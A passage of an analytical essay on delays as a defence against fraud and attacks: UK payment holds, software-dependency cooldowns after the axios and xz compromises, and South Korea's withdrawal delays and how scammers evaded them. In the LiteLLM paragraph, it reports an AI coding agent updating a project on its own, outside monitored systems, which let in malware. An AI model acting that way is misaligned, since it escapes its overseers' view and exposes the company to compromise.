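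A bank can do better by concentrating on large payments, but £34 pays for little of an investigator's time, and it also has to cover the inconvenience to the other 955 customers, some of whom may be businesses trying to pay their staff. This helps to explain why one firm described the prevention of small, one-off scams as "almost non-existent". One bank reported that it held more payments at first but later resolved cases faster and stopped fewer genuine payments. That is encouraging, but without numbers we can't tell whether its holds were worthwhile.

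### Why reported losses rose while scams fell

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, published figures in June 2026 that seem to contradict the evaluation. APP scam losses rose by 19 per cent, from £484 million in 2024 to £576 million in 2025. Losses from consumers' domestic payments through Faster Payments, the closest match to the scams in the evaluation, rose by 20 per cent.

The two sources date scams differently. UK Finance counts a loss in the month when the bank closes the victim's claim, while Frontier Economics counts it in the month when the victim paid. Suppose scammers take £100 million in one year, £140 million in the next and £110 million in the third, and banks close every claim a year after the payment. In the third year, Frontier Economics' figure would fall by 21 per cent and UK Finance's would rise by 40 per cent.

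When Frontier Economics sorted its data by date of claim, it found an increase similar to UK Finance's, so the two sources are consistent. It attributes the gap mainly to slow reporting, especially of investment scams. Investment scams cannot explain the whole gap, because UK Finance's claims were 21 per cent higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023 even without them. Romance scams, which victims are also slow to report, may explain part of the rest.

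Some of the rise may also be real. Monthly scam payments fell from 39,600 before the new rules to an average of 34,700 in the year after them, but reached 44,600 in June 2025, above the 2023 peak. Most of the extra payments were for small purchases. Some banks also reported that scammers had begun splitting large sums into smaller payments to avoid setting off alarms, which raises the number of payments but not the number of victims.

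Other scammers may have switched to international payments, which neither the refund rule nor the four-day hold covers. Consumers' losses from scam payments to foreign accounts rose from an estimated £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and the number of claims rose from 3,200 to 11,900. The £39 million increase is more than half the estimated £73 million fall in losses from domestic scams. Some people in the industry think scammers did switch, but Frontier Economics could not rule out that losses from foreign payments would have risen anyway.

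### What a bank must do during a hold

Given the reporting lags, a bank that just holds a payment and waits can expect few victims to discover the scam. If victims of an investment scam take 18 months on average to realise they have been deceived, and are equally likely to do so on any day, only about one in 100 will do so between a Friday and the following Thursday. Nearly everyone else will still want to pay when the hold ends, so the bank itself has to help them see the scam before then.

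A general fraud warning probably won't be enough, since scammers can prepare their victims for it. The FCA expects banks to explain the specific risk they have found. A customer can easily say yes to "Are you sure?" but will find it harder to ignore being told that a supposed investment company is using a personal account opened nine days ago. The payee's bank is most likely to have that information, so the payer's bank should contact it early in the hold. UK rules encourage this exchange but don't require it, and Frontier Economics found that banks still share little data in real time.

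Someone then has to talk to the customer. Banks call this "breaking the spell" and told the evaluators that it can take experienced staff several calls, some lasting hours. Even then, some victims refuse to believe they are being deceived. The number of trained staff may therefore limit what a hold can achieve more than the length of the hold does. One firm expanded its capacity to review suspicious payments until it was generating about three times as many alerts a week, and the value of the fraud it prevented almost tripled. That value would have risen much less if the extra alerts had mostly been false alarms.

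If the customer still insists on paying, the bank must also decide whether to refuse before the fourth business day ends. A hold gives it no new right to refuse, so it has to check whether its existing terms allow it. Refusing may not be enough, because the victim can try again through another bank. Banks asked the FCA to confirm that they could also use the hold to talk customers out of paying, and the final guidance allows them to discourage customers from sending the money by other means.

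The bank should send genuine payments as soon as it has cleared them, because holding them for the remaining days would cause delay without adding protection. It should then track released payments for at least 18 months. If it checks after only one month, it will count many successful investment scams as false alarms, and may decide to hold fewer payments of that kind.

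## Choosing how long to wait: cooldowns on new software releases

A bank can phone the customer during a hold, but a software team that delays installing a new release usually just waits for other people to examine it. The team's main decision is therefore how long to wait.

### How a hijacked release spreads

Programmers build most software partly from packages, reusable code that other people have written. They download packages from registries, which are public collections such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Packages depend on other packages, so installing one can bring in hundreds.

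Few teams choose every version by hand. A project's settings may accept any compatible newer version, so the next installation can pick up a release published a minute earlier. Other teams use an update tool such as GitHub's Dependabot, which checks the registry and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. A person can review the proposal, or a second program can accept it automatically. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56 per cent of the schedules in Dependabot settings were daily.

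Andrew Nesbitt explains in a survey of these tools that npm and PyPI make a package available worldwide within seconds of publication. An attacker who steals a package maintainer's password can therefore distribute malicious code through the normal update system. The code often runs during installation and searches the computer for passwords and access keys.

On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a hijacked account to publish malicious versions of axios, a package that programs use to fetch data over the internet. According to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), people download axios more than 100 million times a week. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that Dependabot updated the first public project five minutes after the upload. At least 895 public projects adopted a malicious version. Bots opened 154 of the pull requests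 that GitGuardian could still examine, and projects accepted 95 of these, 50 without human involvement. One project had the malicious version in its main code within 56 minutes.

The table shows how long several malicious releases stayed available.

| Release | Published | Time until removal or discovery |
|---|---|---|
| chalk, debug and others | September 2025 | About 2 hours |
| durabletask | May 2026 | About 2 hours |
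| axios | March 2026 | About 3 hours |
| Nx ("s1ngularity") | August 2025 | 4–5 hours |
| Shai-Hulud worm | September and November 2025 | No single time |
| xz Utils | February 2024 | About 5 weeks |
| event-stream | 2018 | More than 2 months |

The times for Nx and durabletask, a Microsoft package, come from Christian Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* (2026). The figure for xz comes from insanitybit (2025), a blogger who opposes cooldowns, and the figure for event-stream comes from a Hacker News user called eranation.

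Shai-Hulud has no single removal time because it was a worm. It stole developers' publishing keys and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. Datadog counted more than 1,300 npm packages compromised by the worm's two waves and the Nx attack combined. A variant in May 2026 published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, and the registry and maintainers removed them within hours.

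A cooldown works better against such a worm than the virus throttle did. If three quarters of developers wait until an infected release has been removed, the worm infects only a quarter as many new victims and spreads correspondingly slower. Unlike a throttle, a cooldown also protects the developer who uses it, which gives developers a selfish reason to adopt one.

Removing a release doesn't end the harm to those who have already installed it. Schneider describes how Grafana Labs, a software company, noticed the May attack the same day and replaced many of its access keys. The company missed one key, which the attackers used to keep reading its code, and they then demanded a ransom.

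### How much evidence supports a short wait

GitHub justifies its three-day default by citing a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026. It names four packages whose malicious versions disappeared within hours, and concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of "these short-lived publishes". It doesn't describe the review's method or say how many of the 21 attacks a three-day wait would have stopped. A cooldown that stopped most of the short-lived attacks could still have stopped far fewer than half of the 21, so GitHub's account of the review isn't enough to choose between waiting three days and waiting ten.

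William Woodruff's count of ten attacks is smaller but more specific. He found that waiting one week would have stopped eight of them, and waiting two weeks would have stopped nine. The exception must be xz, which took five weeks to discover. Woodruff chose well-known attacks, not a random sample. Even if the sample had been random, the true share that a week's wait would stop could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent.

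Popular packages also attract more scrutiny than obscure ones. Savio, in *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful*, points out that if nobody is watching a package, a lack of complaints is no evidence that a release is safe, however long it has been out. A team that depends on many obscure packages should therefore expect less protection than these counts suggest.

### From an option to a default

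Renovate, another update tool, introduced a waiting period in 2019 because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Security became the main motive in 2025. Dependabot added an optional cooldown in July. The package managers pnpm and Yarn, which install JavaScript packages, followed in September, and Bun in October. For Python, uv began letting users set a relative waiting time in December, and pip added an optional cut-off date in January 2026. npm's own installer added a minimum age in February.

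Few projects used the option at first. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that only 135, or 9 per cent, had set a cooldown by the end of April 2026. None of the 135 had abandoned it completely.

Of the 92 projects whose motives the researchers could establish, 83 mentioned security. At least 43 were responding to a warning from a linter, a program that checks settings for common mistakes. Of the projects that set a general delay, 64 per cent chose seven days. That is also the minimum that zizmor, a popular security linter, accepts without a warning, so many teams may have copied the figure rather than calculated it. One project had mistyped the setting, so its delay had no effect.

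The default waiting period matters more than the other options if most people never change it. On 14 July 2026, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced that Dependabot would wait three days after a new release unless a project chose otherwise. Nesbitt and Schneider record that other toolmakers have chosen very different periods.

| Tool | Waiting time | Scope |
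|---|---|---|
| VS Code | 2 hours | Automatic updates of extensions, except from trusted publishers |
| pnpm 11 | 24 hours | New releases, by default |
| Homebrew | 24 hours | npm and PyPI releases used in its own packages |
| Dependabot | 3 days | Routine updates, by default |
| Snyk | 21 days | Automatic upgrades; users cannot change it |

Dependabot's cooldown doesn't delay security updates, because attackers may already be exploiting the flaws they fix. insanitybit suggests that an attacker could abuse this exemption by hijacking a package, reporting a flaw in an older version and presenting the malicious release as the fix. In a forum discussion of *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Woodruff replied that a maintainer normally has to approve such a report on GitHub. He conceded that the approval step wouldn't help if the attacker had taken over the maintainer's whole account.

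### Calculating the waiting time

The best waiting time balances the risk of installing a malicious release against the cost of going without a good one. Let p be the chance that a release is malicious and L the loss from installing it. If people discover malicious releases at a constant rate λ and the registry removes them at once, the chance that one is still available after t hours is again e^(−λt). If each hour of waiting costs c, the expected cost of adopting the release is

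pL · e^(−λt) + ct.

Waiting another hour is worthwhile as long as it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second. The two effects are equal when λpL · e^(−λt) = c, which gives the best waiting time:

T = (1/λ) · ln(λpL/c).

If λpL is less than c, even the first hour costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

Suppose the half-life of discovery is three hours, so that λ is 0.231 per hour. One release in 100,000 is malicious, installing it costs $1 million, and waiting costs one cent an hour. These are illustrative figures. Then pL is $10, λpL/c is 231, and

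T = ln(231)/0.231 = 23.6 hours,

or about a day. Without a wait, each release carries an expected loss of $10. With the best wait, the total falls to 28 cents, of which 24 cents is the cost of waiting. For a company that adopts 5,000 releases a year, that is the difference between $50,000 and about $1,400.

The loss is hard to estimate, but the best wait is not very sensitive to it. Rubrik's *Software supply chain report* links the theft of $8.5 million from users of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet, to Shai-Hulud. Using that figure for L lengthens the wait only from 24 to 33 hours, because each doubling of the loss adds one half-life, or three hours. The speed of discovery has a larger effect. Doubling the half-life to six hours makes the best wait 41 hours.

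Waiting too long also costs less than not waiting long enough. In this example, a 72-hour wait is two days too long and costs 72 cents per release, while a 12-hour wait is only half a day too short and costs 75 cents. A maker who has to choose one default for millions of unfamiliar projects therefore has good reason to add a margin, and three days looks sensible on these assumptions.

Security fixes need different treatment because waiting for them costs more. If going without a fix costs $1 an hour instead of one cent, the best wait falls to less than four hours, and above $2.31 an hour it is best not to wait at all.

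### When some discoveries come late

A single half-life of three hours doesn't fit the 2018 attack on event-stream, which went undetected for more than two months. The attacker was the package's new maintainer. The original author had stopped working on it long before, according to *Software supply chain attacks on crypto and web3* (Monperrus, 2022).

In the earlier example of 100 attacks, one in ten had a half-life of 18 months and the rest had a half-life of three hours. With that mix, the best wait falls slightly, to 23 hours. Waiting another hour costs a cent but reduces the expected loss from the slow attacks by only about a two-hundredth of a cent. The total cost per release rises from 28 cents to $1.27 because almost all the slow attacks get through.

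Malicious releases that take days or weeks to discover have a different effect, because users can avoid them by waiting longer. Savio assumes that people find half of malicious releases after an average of 12 hours, another 30 per cent after three days and the remaining 20 per cent after 60 days. Savio says these figures are guesses, but they show how much the best wait depends on the pattern of late discoveries. The table gives the best wait under each assumption, with p and c unchanged.

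| Loss from a malicious release | All have a 3-hour half-life | One in ten has an 18-month half-life | Savio's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 24 hours | 23 hours | 4.7 days |
| $10 million | 34 hours | 33 hours | 22 days |
| $100 million | 43 hours | 46 hours | 158 days |

For an ordinary company, plausible waits range from about a day to a week. A bank or cryptocurrency exchange has much more to lose, and it can't choose sensibly between two days and five months without knowing how many attacks people discover late, which is where lists of past attacks are least reliable. Such a company would probably do better to examine releases itself, which raises λ, than to wait 158 days.

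How much a cooldown helps also depends on a team's existing update habits. A team that updates once a week already waits three and a half days on average, though it may sometimes install a release that is an hour old. With Savio's mixture, the chance that this team installs a malicious release before anyone discovers it is 34 per cent without a cooldown and 20 per cent with an eight-day one. If such a release reaches one of the team's packages once in ten years, the cooldown prevents one break-in every 69 years. A team that automatically installs updates within minutes gains far more from a cooldown.

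### What if everybody waits?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that relying on others to get hacked first is unfair even while it works, and that the protection might disappear once everyone waits. Woodruff disputes that cooldowns rely on this. In a comment quoted by InfoQ's *GitHub Introduces Default "Cooldown" Policy for Dependabot Version Updates* (2026), he argues that they depend on security scanners finding malware, "not on innocent users being victimized". Companies that sell scanning want to be first to announce an attack because it is good publicity.

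The dispute is partly about numbers. The table assumes that malicious releases have a half-life of three hours when nobody waits, and that discoveries that depend on victims slow down in proportion as fewer people install new releases immediately. It shows how many attacks would then outlast a three-day cooldown.

| Share of the discovery rate that needs victims | 90 per cent of users wait | Everyone waits |
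|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 50 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 4 per cent | 19 per cent |
| All | 19 per cent | 100 per cent |

The objection is decisive only if scanners and researchers contribute almost nothing to finding attacks. If they account for even a tenth of the discovery rate, a three-day cooldown still stops about four attacks in five when everyone waits. This estimate assumes that they are equally good at finding every attack. If they find crude malware immediately but never find the rest, universal waiting stops all the crude malware but nothing else.

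Scanners do find some attacks quickly. In December 2023, an attacker published malicious versions of Ledger's Connect Kit, a package that links websites to cryptocurrency wallets. Blockaid, a security company that sells scanning, reports that its scanner raised an alarm six minutes later, almost two hours and 40 minutes before Ledger released a fix. However, the scanner found the code on a website that was already using it. In the same forum discussion, Woodruff wrote that scanners regularly find malware on PyPI, though much of it is unsophisticated.

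Other malicious releases were discovered only after people had used them. Schneider reports that the maintainers of xinference, a Python package, withdrew three malicious releases within hours of the first report from a user. GitGuardian helped investigate an infection through LiteLLM, another Python package, that was noticed because a computer was unusually busy. An AI coding agent had updated that project by itself, outside the systems that the company's security staff monitored.

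The record is too mixed to estimate the share reliably, but it makes the extreme version of the objection unlikely. Dependabot's new default could provide a better test. If discovery depends on victims, malicious releases should now stay up longer than they did before July 2026, at least in registries where many projects use Dependabot.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes an upload queue instead, in which the registry holds each new release while scanners and volunteers examine it. The registry would also notify the package's maintainers, who might spot a release they hadn't made. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already does something similar, holding new packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" edition.

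A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns and those who forget to apply one when they install a package by hand. It would also put everyone in the right-hand column of the table, where scanners, volunteers and maintainers have to find every problem. *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* (quad) proposes sending each release to a few users first. That would preserve the warning from early users and share the risk more fairly, but some early users would still get hacked.

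In *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, the security company Sonatype argues that a release's age is a poor guide to its safety, and recommends quarantining suspicious releases. Sonatype sells a product that does this. Cooldowns and quarantines work well together, since a cooldown gives scanners more time to check a release, and better scanners shorten the cooldown a team needs.

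### Attacks without a new release

A cooldown checks the age of a release, so an attacker can avoid it by changing an old release. GitHub Actions are small programs that build and test software on GitHub's computers, and projects often refer to them by a version label, or tag. On 24 June 2026, an attacker moved 23 tags of a widely used action to malicious code. Projects that had relied on the same version for months ran the malicious code the next time they built their software. Schneider recommends referring to the exact code by its digital fingerprint, which an attacker can't point to different code.

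The fingerprint helps only if update tools don't change it. GitGuardian found that in an earlier attack of this kind, on the security scanner Trivy, the update tool Renovate had replaced the safe fingerprint with the malicious one in some projects. Tools may also measure a release's age from the wrong date. Nesbitt notes that for GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the code change rather than the release, so code changed 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown.

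### The xz backdoor

The attack on xz Utils targeted a different weakness. xz Utils is a set of free file-compression programs that most Linux systems include, and a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements.

In spring 2022, other people complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. They were probably working with Jia Tan, though nobody has established who any of them were. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions of xz. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces the attack to this long campaign for access. Unlike most of the other attackers in this section, who stole a key or a password, Jia Tan had permission to publish.

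On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 of xz with a backdoor. The malicious code was in files that looked like damaged test data, and a script extracted it when someone built the program. The script was in the download but not in the project's public source code. On many Linux systems, SSH, which administrators use to log in remotely, loads part of xz. The backdoor would have let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands on those machines without logging in.

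The new version soon reached test editions of several Linux systems, including Debian and Fedora. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that SSH logins on his Debian machine took about half a second longer than before. He investigated the delay, found the backdoor and reported it publicly on 29 March, 34 days after the release. Few of the stable editions that most companies use had adopted the new version by then.

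A three-day cooldown would have let version 5.6.0 through on 27 February, a 21-day cooldown on 16 March and a 30-day cooldown on 25 March. These dates understate the problem, because Freund found the backdoor when he did largely by luck, and might not have noticed anything if it had run slightly faster. A queue that notified the maintainers would not have helped either, since one of them was the attacker.

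Some people nevertheless regard xz as a success for delay. One participant in the forum discussion argued that the slow release schedules of systems such as Ubuntu had prevented a much worse outcome. That is fair, but those delays were months rather than days, and they worked because people like Freund were already running the new version. insanitybit asks whether slower adoption would have meant fewer victims or just a later discovery. The free-rider objection is most persuasive for an attack that scanners miss and an early user finds by chance.

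Woodruff guessed that for every ten hijacked packages there might be one malicious maintainer, who could do far more damage. A cooldown handles the common case with little effort, but a team worried about another attack like the one on xz needs a different check. Tanaka and colleagues cite a method for comparing a package with its public source code, which could have revealed the extra script on the first day. But many honest releases also contain files that the source code lacks, so someone would still have had to recognise that the script was malicious.

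## Finding the ways round a delay: South Korea's withdrawal rules, 2012 to 2026

Estimates of how well cooldowns work come mostly from attacks on people who didn't use them. Judging a delay already in force requires knowing how attackers responded to it, and South Korea has an unusually long record of this. Its banks have delayed some withdrawals since 2012 and its cryptocurrency exchanges since 2019. Both delays target voice phishing, in which callers pose as prosecutors, bank staff or relatives and talk victims into handing over money.

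### Ten minutes at the cash machine

ATM Marketplace's *S Korea makes a move to foil phishing scams* (2012) describes the first rule. From 26 June 2012, anyone who received a transfer of 3 million won (then about $2,570) or more had to wait ten minutes before withdrawing it from a cash machine. The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which oversees Korean banks, wanted time to freeze scammers' accounts. In about 75 per cent of cases the money was gone within ten minutes, although most victims realised their mistake as soon as they paid.

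The FSS chose a threshold of 3 million won, which covered about 84 per cent of scammers' demands but less than 10 per cent of honest transfers. It was less clear that a ten-minute delay was long enough, because in that time the victim had to reach a bank and the bank had to freeze the account.

Banks later tightened the rule. It now delays withdrawals for 30 minutes after deposits of 1 million won or more, according to Hana Bank's customer guide, *보이스피싱 사기 예방 제도 및 서비스*. The change suggests that ten minutes was often too short and that scammers had begun to ask for smaller sums.

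Scammers can still avoid the tighter rule by splitting a large payment into smaller ones, as they could with India's proposed one-hour delay. The rule also applies only at machines, so anyone can withdraw the money at once at a bank counter. That exception may be sensible, since a clerk can ask questions that a machine can't.

### From transfers to cash in person

Scammers found it simpler to get round the rule by avoiding bank transfers. Asia Business Daily's *Brazen Voice Phishing Scammer... Started Losing Money on the Spot* reports that transfers made up 89.7 per cent of voice phishing in 2018 and cash handed over in person only 7.5 per cent. Between 26 February and 23 September 2021, Seoul police counted 12,272 cases, of which 77 per cent involved cash handed over in person and about 10 per cent a transfer. In one case, a 68-year-old man gave 75 million won to a supposed FSS employee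 who came to his home. He had phoned the FSS first, but the gang intercepted the call.

The delay protects money that has arrived in a scammer's account. When the victim withdraws cash and hands it to a stranger, there is no scammer's account to freeze or delay withdrawals from.

The delay probably contributed to the shift from transfers to cash, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause. Collecting cash is risky because someone has to meet the victim and may be caught, so scammers are unlikely to have chosen it unless transfers had become much less profitable. Asia Business Daily attributes the change to delayed withdrawals and account freezes together. But in 2018, six years after the delay took effect, nearly nine in ten scams still used transfers. Either scammers took years to adapt or something else changed after 2018, such as how quickly banks froze accounts.

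The two sets of figures may also cover different areas, but the number of transfer scams almost certainly fell. If it had stayed the same while their share of voice phishing dropped from 89.7 to 10 per cent, the total would have had to grow about ninefold.

Victims lost about 774 billion won to voice phishing of all kinds in 2021, according to *Financial Measures to Stamp Out Vishing Scams* (2022), a release from the Financial Services Commission, which sets Korean financial policy. A bank that counted only transfers would have thought the problem nearly solved. By 2025 total losses had reached a record 1,258 billion won, or more than $900 million. British scammers' apparent move to foreign payments and traders' move from Eurex to Paris are milder examples of the same displacement.

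### Three exchanges switch off their delay

Scammers can also turn stolen money into cryptocurrency, as the Korean news report *거래소 출금 지연 뚫는 보이스피싱, 사기이용계좌 59%가 예외…송금했다면 3곳 동시 신고* (채, 2026) describes. The victim pays into a bank account linked to a crypto exchange, and the money reaches the scammer's account on the exchange. The scammer buys cryptocurrency there and sends it to another exchange or a private wallet, which makes it hard to trace. The delay applies to this last transfer.

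Exchanges adopted the withdrawal delay voluntarily in 2019. New users generally had to wait 72 hours after depositing won before they could withdraw any cryptocurrency. In the second half of 2024, three exchanges suspended the delay, saying it inconvenienced customers. Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb and Other Exchanges Resume Withdrawal Delay System* gives figures the FSS released in May 2025 on how often banks suspended payments because of voice phishing.

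| Exchange | Delay suspended | Payment suspensions a month, before | After | Won involved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbit | July 2024 | 0 | 29 | 0 | 295 million |
| Bithumb | September 2024 | 13 | 402 | 26 million | 1,016 million |
| Coinone | October 2024 | 3 | 83 | 115 million | 7,773 million |

The published amounts are less reliable than the numbers of cases. After the change, the average case involved 2.5 million won at Bithumb and 94 million at Coinone, a 37-fold difference that is hard to explain between two similar businesses. Across all exchanges in mid-2025, the average was about 89 million won per fraudulent account, so Coinone's amounts look plausible and Bithumb's look far too low. One of the published figures may have the wrong unit.

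After the exchanges dropped the delay, the cases rose about 31-fold at Bithumb and 28-fold at Coinone. This is stronger evidence than exists for most delays, because the exchanges dropped it in different months and for a reason unrelated to fraud. If they had dropped it because scams had become rare, a later rise might only have been a return to normal.

But other things were changing at the time. FSC's *KoFIU Unveils H2 2024 Survey Result on Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2025) found that growth in the Korean crypto market accelerated in the same half-year, and a busier market attracts more scammers. Fraud was also increasing generally. The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at five large banks rose from 4,343 in 2024 to 8,760 in 2025, although a doubling explains only a small part of a thirtyfold increase.

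A more serious objection is that scammers may have moved from exchanges that kept the delay to those that dropped it. A comparison group could have answered both objections, but the published figures don't include one. Suppose cases at an exchange that kept the delay had doubled from 20 to 40 a month. Bithumb's cases would then probably have doubled anyway, from 13 to 26, leaving 376 of the 402 to attribute to the missing delay. If the other exchange's cases had instead fallen from 20 to 5, up to 15 of Bithumb's extra cases might have come from there.

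Monthly figures would also help. A jump at Korbit in July and at Bithumb only in September would point strongly to the delay, while a simultaneous jump at all three exchanges would suggest a common cause. The published averages don't show which of these happened. Still, such a large rise at all three makes it likely that the delay had been keeping many scammers away.

### The accounts that didn't have to wait

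The three exchanges planned to bring the delay back in May 2025. DAXA (2025), the exchanges' association, announced that every exchange trading in won had adopted a common version on 24 June. A customer's first deposit blocks all crypto withdrawals for 72 hours, and each later deposit blocks the withdrawal of an equal value for 24 hours.

But each exchange could still exempt customers under its own conditions. Regulators later examined 2,526 accounts that scammers had used between June and September 2025. 채 reports that 1,490 of them, or 59 per cent, qualified for an exemption. Those accounts handled 170.5 billion of the 225.7 billion won involved, or 75.5 per cent, so even a delay that worked perfectly could have held back less than a quarter of the money.

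| | Fraudulent accounts | Exempt | Share exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange A | 1,075 | 636 | 59% |
| Exchange B | 950 | 810 | 85% |
| All others | 501 | 44 | 9% |

The last row, calculated by subtraction, shows that the problem was concentrated in two exchanges. Exchange B based its exemptions on how often a customer had deposited and withdrawn money, a record that a scammer could probably build up quickly. Exchange A used trading days and membership history, which take longer to acquire, but a scammer could get both by using someone else's old account.

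The exempt accounts also handled more money, an average of 114 million won each compared with 53 million for the rest. Scammers may have saved these accounts for the largest thefts, or may have got more money out of them before anyone froze them.

These figures don't prove that scammers sought out exemptions. If 59 per cent of honest customers were also exempt, scammers could have ended up with the same share by chance. The figures also don't show how much money victims lost for good, since an account counts as fraudulent even if a bank freezes it in time. The period also includes the first 23 days of June, before the common rules began.

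Fraud didn't fall back to its earlier level after the delay was restored. Before the suspension, the three exchanges together averaged 16 cases a month. In mid-2025 there were about 630 fraudulent accounts a month across all exchanges, and about 260 of those were subject to the delay. The two counts measure slightly different things, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. Scammers who had learned to use the exchanges while the delay was off apparently kept using them.

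### The April 2026 rules

In April 2026, regulators replaced the exchanges' separate conditions for exemptions with a common standard. Exchanges must now consider how many trades a customer has made, how long they have been trading, and how much they have deposited and withdrawn. The standard also lists cases in which exchanges can't grant an exemption, and requires them to check exempt customers' sources of funds at least once a year. When regulators applied the standard to customer records from the end of 2025, the number of exempt customers fell by more than 99 per cent.

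If scammers' accounts had lost their exemptions in the same proportion, fewer than 15 of the 1,490 would have stayed exempt. That forecast is too optimistic, because the test used accounts that scammers had chosen under the old conditions, and scammers now have a reason to look for accounts that meet the new ones.

Voice phishing losses have since fallen to 420 billion won in the first nine months of 2026, from 987 billion a year earlier, according to government figures reported by 이 (2026) in *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓*. The number of cases halved.

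The April rules can't have started this fall in losses, because losses had been lower than a year earlier in every month since October 2025, according to police figures in 김 (2026), *1090억→257억…지독했던 보이스피싱 확 꺾였다*. Police credit a joint response unit that opened in late September 2025 and has had 61,000 accounts on messaging and other online platforms blocked. 이데일리's *AI로 의심 번호 거르고 변작기 단속했더니…피싱 피해 `절반`* (2026) gives another explanation, the blocking of suspicious phone numbers. A platform for banks to share scam data also started in October 2025, according to FSC's *Anti-Vishing Information Sharing via ASAP Available for Financial, Telecom and Investigation Data* (2026).

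The fall in losses became steeper after April. Losses were 53 per cent lower than a year earlier from January to July, and about 72 per cent lower in August and September. The new rules may have helped, but so may any of the other measures. The totals don't show whether the rules helped, because they don't separate money that passed through exchanges from the rest.

They also leave out other kinds of fraud. AsiaOne's *Korean retail investors lost $318m from scams during stock swing* (2026) carries a Reuters report that losses to fraudulent stock-tip chatrooms rose by a fifth in the first half of 2026, to 336 billion won. These losses rose by about 56 billion won, while voice phishing losses fell by roughly 350 billion over the same six months. Even if scammers who had given up voice phishing caused the whole increase, it would offset only about a sixth of that fall. Volatile share prices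 may explain the increase just as well.

Scammers might also use unregistered crypto dealers. DAXA (2026) reported 12 of them to the police in June. The illegal trading desks among them charged average fees of between 1.5 and 10 per cent. A scammer who used one would still keep at least 90 per cent of the money, so closing the exchanges to scammers may add only a modest cost unless the police also close these businesses.

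Regulators have meanwhile made it easier to use the time a delay provides. A law in force since 1 October 2026 extends payment suspensions and refunds to crypto exchanges (Jung, 2026, *New protections for voice phishing victims involving virtual assets*). In November the FSC announced that exchanges will also be able to halt deposits and withdrawals when they merely suspect a break-in by hackers (윤, 2026, *해킹 의심 시 코인 입출금 막는다⋯금융위, 거래소 보안 강화*). Exchanges that can't monitor their systems around the clock may process transactions only during monitored hours.

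### Account blackmail

Criminals now use account freezes to extort money. In "account blackmail", they send a small amount of stolen money to a stranger's account, wait for the bank to freeze the account and then demand payment to have the freeze lifted. Hana Bank warns that criminals do this to many accounts at once, sending the money directly from a phishing victim's account. It costs them almost nothing, because the money is stolen and they need only the account numbers.

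The longer a freeze lasts, the more its victim will pay to end it. A shopkeeper who can't pay suppliers for two months might reasonably give in. Until recently, banks had no deadline for reviewing objections, and some freezes lasted months. Asia Business Daily's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?* describes the remedy the FSS introduced in May 2026. Banks must normally decide within five business days, or 13 if they have to request more documents twice.

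For small deposits, the bank can also release everything except the suspicious amount, which is probably the better remedy. If a criminal sends 50,000 won to an account holding 20 million, a partial freeze locks up only the 50,000 won instead of the full 20.05 million, so the account holder has no reason to pay. However, the quicker procedure applies only if the account has no earlier suspensions and its other transactions are clearly living expenses, so it may not help the shopkeeper.

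Honest customers can lose access to their money without any blackmail. The Korea Times reports that the five large banks took temporary measures against 157,000 transactions in 2025, of which 8,760 turned out to be fraud. That is about one in 18, up from one in 29 in 2024. Most of the others were probably genuine, though some may have been unconfirmed scams.

### How to judge a delay in force

The Korean record suggests a procedure for anyone who runs a delay or has to decide whether to keep one.

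1. Take a baseline. Before the delay starts, record each month how much money victims lose for good, and keep the monthly figures rather than one average. The number of frozen accounts is a poor substitute. 최 (2026), in *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대…"송금 전 차단 체계로 바꿔야*, reports that Korean banks froze 102,307 accounts in 2025, up from 57,990 in 2021, while the share of stolen money that victims recovered fell from 35.9 to 26.3 per cent.

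2. Stagger the start. If some institutions begin several months before others, the late starters show what would have happened anyway. Korea's exchanges did this by accident when they dropped the delay, but the common rules of June 2025 removed the comparison by applying to every won exchange from the same day. Where all customers use one institution, it can start with a random group of them.

3. Count losses outside the covered channel. For a delay on bank transfers, that includes cash, cryptocurrency and foreign payments. A fall in the covered channel is only good news to the extent that the total falls too.

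4. Audit the exemptions. For each fraud, record whether the delay applied, and find out what share of honest customers is exempt. If 59 per cent of fraudulent accounts and 10 per cent of honest ones were exempt, an exempt account would be about 13 times as likely to be fraudulent as one that had to wait.

5. Track the age of the accounts that criminals use. If it rises from days to years after a rule starts to reward long trading histories, they are probably buying or borrowing old accounts. It is also worth checking how soon money leaves once a delay ends. Japan's financial regulator did this when it asked crypto exchanges for similar limits in August 2026: FSA's *暗号資産を用いた詐欺被害等防止に向けた対策の一層の強化について（要請）* (2026) singles out customers who make large or frequent withdrawals soon after a limit expires.

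## Attacks that a delay cannot catch

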